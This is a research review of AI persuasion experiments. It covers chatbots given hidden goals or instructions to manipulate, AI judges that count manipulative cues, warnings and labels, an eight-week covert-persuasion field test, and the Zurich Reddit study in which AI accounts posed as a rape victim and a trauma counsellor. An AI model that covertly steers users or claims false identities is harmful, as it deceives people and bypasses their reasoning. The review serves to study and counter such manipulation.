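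On health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and it was significantly worse at strengthening existing preferences. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the equivalent chatbot on policy. Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it stick closely to the material in its instructions. The cards were also stronger here, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and this may explain the weak result as much as poor persuasion by the AI does.

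The Indian results differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their existing views but more likely to sign a petition, ask for advice or give up money. But the comparisons combine people who talked to a chatbot with people who only read cards, so they don't show whether Indians are easier or harder for an AI to influence. Indian participants may generally be more willing to sign and donate, or may have found the payments and the invented organisations more attractive.

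### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by looking for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming or disparaging another group, casting doubt on sources such as the news, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They used a second AI model to check every reply in the policy conversations and mark any cues.

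When the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue. When it had only a hidden goal, 8.8 percent did, so an operator could produce this behaviour without asking for it, by giving a chatbot something to promote.

These rates are per reply, and every conversation had at least five replies. If cues occurred independently, about 84 percent of five-reply conversations with the first chatbot would contain at least one cue, as would about 37 percent with the second (1 − 0.912^5). In practice, cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would make both shares lower.

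The count depends heavily on who labels the examples, because people disagree about, for example, whether a message is an appeal to fear or a fair warning. The AI judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human labels only 57 percent of the time on difficult ones. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with ordinary people no more often than by chance.

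When the researchers repeated the test with an AI playing the user, the rates more than doubled, to 64.5 percent with instructions to manipulate and 22.3 percent with only a hidden goal. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated users could therefore greatly overestimate how often it would manipulate real ones. In the same simulation, the judge found cues in just 1.9 percent of replies from a chatbot whose only instruction was to help the user decide. The judge evidently doesn't flag replies indiscriminately, so the extra cues probably come from giving the model a side to promote.

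### Why more manipulation did not reliably work better

On policy, the rate of cues more than tripled when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, but the results barely changed. With the instructions, 49 percent of people changed sides, compared with 46 percent without them, and 40 percent signed, compared with 39 percent. Neither difference was significant. One likely reason is that both chatbots argued a one-sided case and responded to what the person said. If this accounted for most of the persuasion, adding an appeal to guilt would have little effect.

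Some cues may also backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the chatbot urged in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on their sources of information. If both patterns are causal, the effects of different cues could cancel out when a chatbot mixes them.

The first pattern may also have arisen because the chatbot tried guilt only after its arguments had failed. Appeals to guilt would then be correlated with failure without causing it. The researchers didn't randomly assign individual cues, so the correlations don't establish causation. They also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance.

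Instructions to manipulate did increase the AI's influence in the other two subjects. On health, 55 percent of people changed sides with these instructions, compared with 41 percent without them. On investments, 49 percent strongly reinforced their existing preference, compared with 42 percent. But the judge counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulation produced these gains. People in the health conversations also rated the version with these instructions as more knowledgeable and more engaging, which may partly explain its greater influence.

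Developers already use tests like these before they release a model, and Google reported earlier results from this research when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Counting cues is attractive because it needs no human participants once a judge is available. It also records attempts to bypass someone's reasoning, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as a harm even when they fail. But the count poorly predicts how many people will change their minds, and neither measure shows whether anyone ended up worse off. For example, switching to a riskier fund may suit a 25-year-old but ruin someone about to retire.

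Counting cues can also miss manipulation that uses none of the listed ones. Both policy chatbots hid their goal and argued for only one side, yet participants' average agreement that the chatbot had been balanced and objective was 3.7 out of 5 for the version with only a hidden goal and 3.5 for the other. A chatbot that earned a commission on the riskier fund could recommend it calmly, with accurate figures, and leave out the reasons against it, and the judge would find no cues to mark.

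## Experiments on warnings, labels and perceived bias

People might resist a persuasive chatbot if they knew what it was, or what its operator wanted from them. Researchers have tried labelling messages as AI-written, warning people about AI persuasion, telling them that a model is politically biased, and letting them hear the other side. Labels made little difference to how persuasive the messages were, but several warnings cut persuasion by a quarter to a half. The main experiments measured their results in the same session, so they don't show whether the protection lasts.

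A warning can also do harm if it makes people dismiss true claims along with false ones. Suppose a chatbot moves people's beliefs by 10 points whether or not it is right, and it is right in four out of five conversations. A warning that halves its influence prevents 5 points of error in the conversation where the chatbot is wrong, but also prevents 5 points of correct learning in each of the other four. A warning that reduced only the influence of false claims would be better, but few of the experiments tested both true and false claims.

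### Labels on AI-written messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

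Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 2.0. About 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label doesn't explain the small difference. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. Since the researchers had corrected any factual errors, the results show no sign that labels put people off accurate messages.

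Labels did not reduce persuasion in live conversations either. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults, run in the week before the EU began to require that people be told when they are talking to an AI. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information.

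Neither experiment tested labels on a forum where invented residents pose as real ones. A label would reveal more there, because it would show that the apparent majority was fake.

Some earlier studies found a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But such ratings poorly predict how much a message changes opinions.

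Labels have more effect when people are judging whether something happened. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of news headlines by 2.7 points, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A good warning should avoid this general loss of trust. Labeling false headlines as false lowered their perceived accuracy by 9.3 points.

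*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in what the image seemed to show by 0.14 standard deviations. In the second, a label that also warned the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34. All the images were misleading, so the study can't show whether the labels would also make people doubt honest ones. One plausible reason labels affect images more than arguments is that a picture of an event is good evidence only if a camera took it, whereas an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

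### Warnings about persuasion

A third group in the British experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue, its method and the order to hide its goal. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They didn't leave the conversation early, wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group and reported arguing back more. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the chatbot's goal from the effect of learning that its operator wanted it kept secret.

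Disclosure of this kind depends on an honest operator, but a general lesson about AI does not. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a lesson of one short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked to a chatbot that usually argued against their own view, either on housing or on one of 15 other political issues.

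The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (95 percent interval: 37 to 60 percent). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue gave no significant extra protection.

The figure of one half is less certain than the interval suggests. In points, the average reduction was 2.1 and the average change without a warning was 8.4, so the reduction would be only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently. No group had a neutral conversation, so some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion. In that case, the warning blocked more than a quarter of the real effect.

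Participants' trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. That is encouraging, but a warning could still make people discount accurate claims in the conversation that follows, even if their general trust in AI stays the same. Orchinik and Rand didn't test the warning with a chatbot that was trying to correct a false belief, and they say future work should.

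The wording of a warning can matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports medical decision experiments in which people followed fewer incorrect suggestions when the researchers emphasised how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right.

Warnings worked much less well in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to promote.

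| How the shop promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively recommended them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot recommended them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

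The share of people who chose a promoted book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Without the warning and labels, the share was 41 points above the 20 percent expected by chance. Halving that excess would take a fall of about 20 points, well beyond even the 12-point end of the interval.

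Shoppers may have had little reason to resist, since they wanted a recommendation and the promoted books, which the researchers chose at random, were no worse on average than the others. In the political experiments, by contrast, most people had an existing opinion to defend. The seller lost more by hiding its intent than by admitting it, as open persuasion with labels beat hidden persuasion by about 15 points.

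Warnings can also fail when an AI influences people without presenting an argument. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. The suggestions could influence even people who ignored them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

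### Accusations of political bias

Politicians in both main US parties have accused AI systems of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how such accusations affect persuasion. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of one such belief over three rounds.

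Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to many Democrats, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent interval 16 to 40). The milder warning reduced it by 23 percent. Among people who had held the belief firmly, 34 percent of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest one. People who read the strongest warning also wrote more and were more argumentative.

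If the economists are right, this resistance left people worse informed. People's general trust in chatbots also fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and they became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A politician whose claims chatbots keep correcting could therefore weaken the corrections by accusing the chatbots of bias. The politician wouldn't have to say anything false, since the researchers found facts about Altman that could alarm either party.

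A more even-handed notice, which said that AI systems may be biased but didn't name a side, had almost no effect (0.03 points on the same scale, by DiGiuseppe and Robison's estimate). It described chatbots as helpful tools whose designers try to make them balanced. Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which did work, said someone might have set up the chatbot to manipulate people. People may have more reason to resist a source with a motive than one that is just imperfect.

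### Hearing the other side

An opponent can point out flaws that a general warning can't. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy wrote three messages of up to 100 words. Before and after reading the debate, participants picked the answer they thought was right.

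The share of people who picked the right answer rose from 41 to 58 percent. Another group questioned a single AI, which argued for the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others. Their accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent. The single AI may still have persuaded people, because accuracy would also stay level if it moved them equally well toward right and wrong answers.

The percentages imply that only 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned the single AI, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also started unusually low, which gave it more room to improve. But two further groups read debates before discussing them. Reading alone raised their accuracy from 52 to 63 percent and from 50 to 54 percent, and the discussions added no measurable gain. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 percent after reading,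 which makes a moderate benefit more believable.

The questions had correct answers, and presumably few participants cared much about them. People may be less willing to follow the better argument on immigration or taxes, where they also disagree about values. The closest political evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who found that a later correction undid the effect of a chatbot's argument for a conspiracy theory.

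In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) put each participant in a text conversation with two AIs, one acting as a persuader and the other as a fellow listener. Participants changed their attitudes more when the AI listener gave in and less when it resisted. An operator who controls both AIs can make sure that the listener agrees.

### When rival persuaders cancel out

Two equally persuasive campaigns would leave opinion unchanged if the same people heard both at about the same time and neither side had the better case. Otherwise, their effects may not cancel out.

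Suppose each side's chatbot moves people by 8 points and 40 percent of the effect remains after a month. If one side talks to voters a month before the election and the other the day before, the first side's effect will have shrunk to 3.2 points, leaving the later side with a net advantage of 4.8 points. A campaign with more money can afford to do both. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) also found an advantage for the system that spoke second in debates between AI systems on subjective questions, though this may not carry over to voters.

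Rival campaigns can also divide people without changing the average opinion. Suppose half of the public rates a policy at 60 and the other half at 40. If each campaign reaches only its own side and moves it 8 points further from the middle, the average stays at 50, but the gap grows from 20 points to 36. This could happen if people mostly talk to chatbots that share their politics.

Unequal access to AI is another problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against expert persuaders, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Each conversation had only one persuader, so the study doesn't show how well a skilled debater could answer the AI in front of the same listener.

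Giving both sides the same model wouldn't necessarily make them equal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. Some positions are also easier to bring up. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, universal basic income came up with 65 percent of users when the chatbot favoured it and 56 percent when the chatbot opposed it.

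On factual questions, evenly matched rivals might move people towards the truth overall, rather than cancel each other out. In the quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude was about twice as persuasive when it argued for the right answer as when it argued for a wrong one, and the science debates also moved people towards the truth on balance. But a false campaign can overcome that advantage by reaching more people. If true claims move people by 10 points and false ones by 5, the false campaign has the larger total effect once it reaches more than twice as many people.

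## Field experiments and how many people AI persuasion reaches

Nearly all the experiments described so far paid people to talk with a persuasive chatbot or read its arguments. In ordinary life, the subject has to come up first. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, suggests that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that this ability has had any real influence so far.

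The best direct test is the November 2026 field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues asked what a company could achieve by steering its users more subtly.

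Researchers built their own assistant, with web search and voice, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Fewer than one in a thousand signed up, although the study paid every participant $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant through tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income. The other two groups, 1,738 people in total, used the assistant without that instruction. At the end, one of these two groups, with 632 people, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

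The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against a basic income, at most once per conversation. If someone asked how to budget after losing a job, for example, it might explain what a basic income is and mention that regular payments would make a gap in income easier to survive.

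Velez and colleagues chose this subject to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Many Americans have no firm opinion on it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to job losses that AI might cause.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
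| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the preregistered one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the intended direction, but the change in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

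### Why the covert chatbot did so little

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, and the assistant mentioned a basic income in 3.4 percent of them, or about two per person.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see one, so in all three groups they put an economics story at the top of every user's daily news digest and added suggested conversation topics about money. These changes raised the share to 60 percent, and the rest never saw a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching 60 percent would have taken another 11 weeks.

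The assistant would have had even fewer opportunities to persuade people on many other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was

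0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

One open conversation had an effect of 0.36, compared with an estimated 0.07 for the covert chatbot among the users it reached. The full gap between the two methods is a factor of about 10.6 (0.36 / 0.034). Limited reach accounts for a factor of about 2 (1 / 0.51), and the weakness of the arguments among those they did reach accounts for the remaining factor of about 5. Even if the covert chatbot had reached every user, it would have had only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The estimate of 0.07 is imprecise, but the top of its 95 percent interval, 0.14, is still well below 0.36.

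The covert arguments were brief. The sentences that named a basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the arguments were open. The covert arguments also appeared in the middle of conversations about other things, and a person who wants help with a budget has little reason to stop and think about an aside on welfare policy.

Forgetting may also have contributed. The open conversation took place minutes before the final questions, whereas a covert mention could have come weeks earlier. Among people who had given the assistant a chance to make such a mention in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.14 after the same adjustment for reach. These people weren't randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

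It is less clear whether more mentions would have helped. Velez and colleagues replayed people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third averaged 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. Even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

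An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction can change opinions when people discuss the subject. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. For some, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, while it gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03, which could be chance, about nine weeks after the instruction ended.

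So secrecy was probably not the main obstacle. An operator that can get users to discuss a subject at length may be able to persuade them without revealing that it is trying to.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group rated the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did (0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each). But they did not trust it measurably less, and they sent about as many messages as the control group.

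Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying to persuade more people would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make users more likely to notice and leave. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased (1.28 standard deviations above a neutral chat). Outsiders could also catch a covert campaign by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.

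This trade-off is plausible, but the experiment provides only modest evidence for it. The reactions were small, and participants had a financial reason to keep using the assistant whatever they thought of it. Saying they would leave also had few consequences for them. Someone with years of conversations stored with one company may put up with more bias than someone testing a new product.

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The payments, the news story and the suggested topics all created extra opportunities for it, and opinions on a basic income should be easier to change than opinions on a presidential candidate. Users also seldom raise elections themselves. In late September 2026, elections were the subject of about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude.

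Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers gave the assistant only a mild instruction in its system prompt and did no post-training to make the model more persuasive. They also didn't slant the assistant's web search results. Participants knew they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

The experiment can't show how long the covert effect lasts. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it because there was so little effect to follow.

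### Personalised assistants over time

Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the four weeks, which is a short time to build trust. The covert effect was 0.06 standard deviations among people who trusted the assistant and 0.02 among those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance. If trust does make people easier to persuade, an assistant that someone has used for years might be considerably more persuasive.

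Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied how such a relationship begins. They asked 992 people to discuss their personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user's personality, hobbies and life events. A control group's chatbot had no information about its user.

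People felt closer to the chatbot each day, and rated it as more competent and useful. These changes were about the same in all three groups, even though people with a personalised chatbot clearly noticed that it knew more about them. Repeated contact seems to have mattered more than personal information. However, every group used a chatbot, so some of the change might have come from getting used to the surveys.

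After the first session, both personalised groups reported following the chatbot's advice less than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people can find a chatbot intrusive if it seems to know them before they know it. But the group whose chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day was just as reluctant, so the instructions to personalise may have caused the effect, rather than the information itself. Advice-taking then rose in all the groups, fastest among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire.

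In an exploratory analysis, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster among those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions than in the control group, although they didn't report being more open. If this result holds up, a chatbot with a memory would gradually collect more of the details that a persuader might use.

By the end of the week, participants were on average more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues also report that the control group and the group whose chatbot had a memory had become less comfortable asking people for advice. If this continued for months, people might have fewer conversations in which someone could question what the chatbot had told them.

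None of these chatbots was trying to change anyone's mind, so the study doesn't measure persuasion. But its results suggest that a persuader could gain more from an assistant people use every day than from a detailed file on each person. This fits the British experiments, in which personal information added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation.

### The cost of reaching a voter

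A campaign doesn't have an assistant that people already use every day, so it has to pay to bring them to its chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost in the 2025 preprint of their study, which later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. In their receive-then-accept framework, the cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that the message changes that person's mind.

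They tried three ways of finding people to talk to. One was an advertising campaign on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, plus about 5 cents to run the AI model. In their survey experiment, the effect after five weeks was about 5 percentage points. If these conversations had the same effect, one in 20 would win a supporter, at a cost of about $74 per supporter ($3.68 / 0.05).

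For comparison, they used an unskippable YouTube advertisement at 5 cents per view, the price campaign staff reported from the 2024 election. Their video had also raised support by about 5 points after five weeks, but they assumed that only 1 percent of this effect would remain outside a survey.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
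| Unskippable YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect by 99 percent and didn't cut the chatbot's at all. For the video, they used the lowest of their 12 experts' estimates because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The median estimate would leave 14 percent of the video's effect, or 0.7 points, and persuading a voter would cost about $7. If the chatbot's effect were also cut to 14 percent, persuading a voter who reached it through an ordinary advertisement would cost about $530.

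Nobody knows the right reduction for a chatbot. People who choose to talk to one may pay more attention than people waiting for a video to end. But when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, the people who came through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than the survey participants. Their figures are best read as showing how much the answer depends on assumptions about conditions outside the survey.

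The limits on scale depend less on those assumptions. Of the 8,253 people shown the advertisement that offered $1, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, with the full 5-point effect, about 57,000 votes. The survey site had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes. "Votes" is a loose term here, because the experiment measured support for cheaper university fees, not how anyone voted.

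Newer models are more persuasive than those in the preprint. A chatbot with twice the lasting effect would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but it wouldn't make more people click on the advertisement.

### Effect, reach and durability combined

The following referendum is hypothetical. Five million people vote in it, and one campaign advertises a chatbot a month before polling day. One percent of voters talk to it, the conversation raises support among them by 10 percentage points, and 40 percent of that effect is left when they vote. The change in support across the electorate is

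10 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.04 percentage points,

or 2,000 voters.

| Method | Effect on those reached, in points | Reach | Share of effect left on polling day | Change in support, in points | Voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised chatbot, a month before | 10 | 1% | 40% | 0.04 | 2,000 |
| Advertised chatbot, the day before | 10 | 1% | 100% | 0.10 | 5,000 |
| Advertised chatbot with ten times the reach, a month before | 10 | 10% | 40% | 0.40 | 20,000 |
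| Covert persuasion by a popular assistant until polling day | 1 | 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 15,000 |

Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the result, but they don't have equal room to grow. A chatbot that already moves people by 10 points is unlikely to move them by 100, and the share of the effect that lasts can't exceed 100 percent. A campaign that reaches 1 percent of voters could in principle reach many times more. Timing also matters because, in the experiments with expert persuaders, only about a seventh of AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

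The last row uses the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues estimated for covert persuasion, an average that includes users who never saw an argument. This effect is a tenth the size of the open conversation's, but the assistant wins more than seven times as many voters as the chatbot advertised a month before, because its operator already has an audience. A small average effect is therefore less reassuring when the persuader is a company with millions of users.

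There are strong reasons to think 15,000 is too high. The true effect could be zero, and the 1-point estimate comes from a subject on which people should be easy to persuade. The researchers also paid participants to use the assistant often. But Velez and colleagues accept that even effects of the size they found could matter in a close election.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the people a campaign reaches are as easy to persuade as those in the experiments. Voters who choose to discuss a referendum with a chatbot probably care about politics more than most, and may be harder to persuade. The first three rows could then be too high as well.

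### The Reddit experiment

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, post their opinions and invite others to change them. The original poster awards a mark called a delta to any reply that succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly took part using AI accounts.

According to their unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Some replies used only the post itself. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The rest came from a model trained on replies that had won deltas. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, an AI judge picked the best, and one of the accounts posted it.

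According to the abstract, 17 percent of the basic replies won a delta, compared with 18 percent of the personalised replies and 9 percent of the replies from the specially trained model. The figure for human replies was 3 percent. The personalised replies supposedly did better than 99 percent of individual users.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, that telling people would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The information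 scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

The university at first defended publication, saying the study had yielded important insights at minimal risk, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, though its advice wasn't binding. The researchers had also used an AI model to profile users and had falsely told it that those users had consented.

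The results are weak evidence of how persuasive AI is. The researchers randomised only the type of AI reply, so their comparison of AI with people isn't an experiment. The human figure covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The AI also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events.

The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 they had commented on. People who disliked the replies may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would inflate the success rate. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Spread over all 1,061 posts, that would be a rate of 6.6 percent, although some deleted posts may also have produced deltas. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or 7.7 percent. Both rates are far below 18 percent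 but still above 3 percent.

False identities are an even bigger problem. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. In 43 percent, the AI claimed an identity such as a profession, an ethnicity or a personal history. In 65 percent, it appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. A reader who gave a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may have been persuaded more by the claimed experience than by the argument, and a human liar might have done just as well. The released data don't include which group each reply belonged to, so Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't separate the effect of the claimed experience from that of the argument.

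A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. The forum's users agree in advance to consider changing their minds, and they can award a delta for a modest change of view. The experiment did not include a follow-up weeks later to see whether the changes lasted. It does support one finding from the controlled studies, because any advantage the personalised replies had over the basic ones was small enough to be due to chance.

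The abstract says that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. But a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Both statements could be true, since a platform can look at technical data that ordinary readers never see. If so, forum readers may find it hard to protect themselves from covert AI accounts, and may depend on the platform to find and remove them quickly. In this case, the accounts posted for four months.

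## AI in elections, influence operations and public consultations

Campaigns, governments and voters now use AI in politics outside of experiments. Because there is no control group, observers can often establish that someone used AI, and sometimes how many people saw the result, but rarely whether it changed anyone's mind.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, concluded that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread. Since then, candidates and voters have used AI in the US midterm elections, and OpenAI has reported the most far-reaching influence operation it has disrupted. There is still no good evidence that AI persuasion has decided an election.

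### Campaigns that text voters

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of political campaigns were trying out chatbots to text voters. Campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots this way in his campaign, although he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI".

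According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business expect AI to revolutionise campaigning, while others think political texts are annoying and AI won't improve them.

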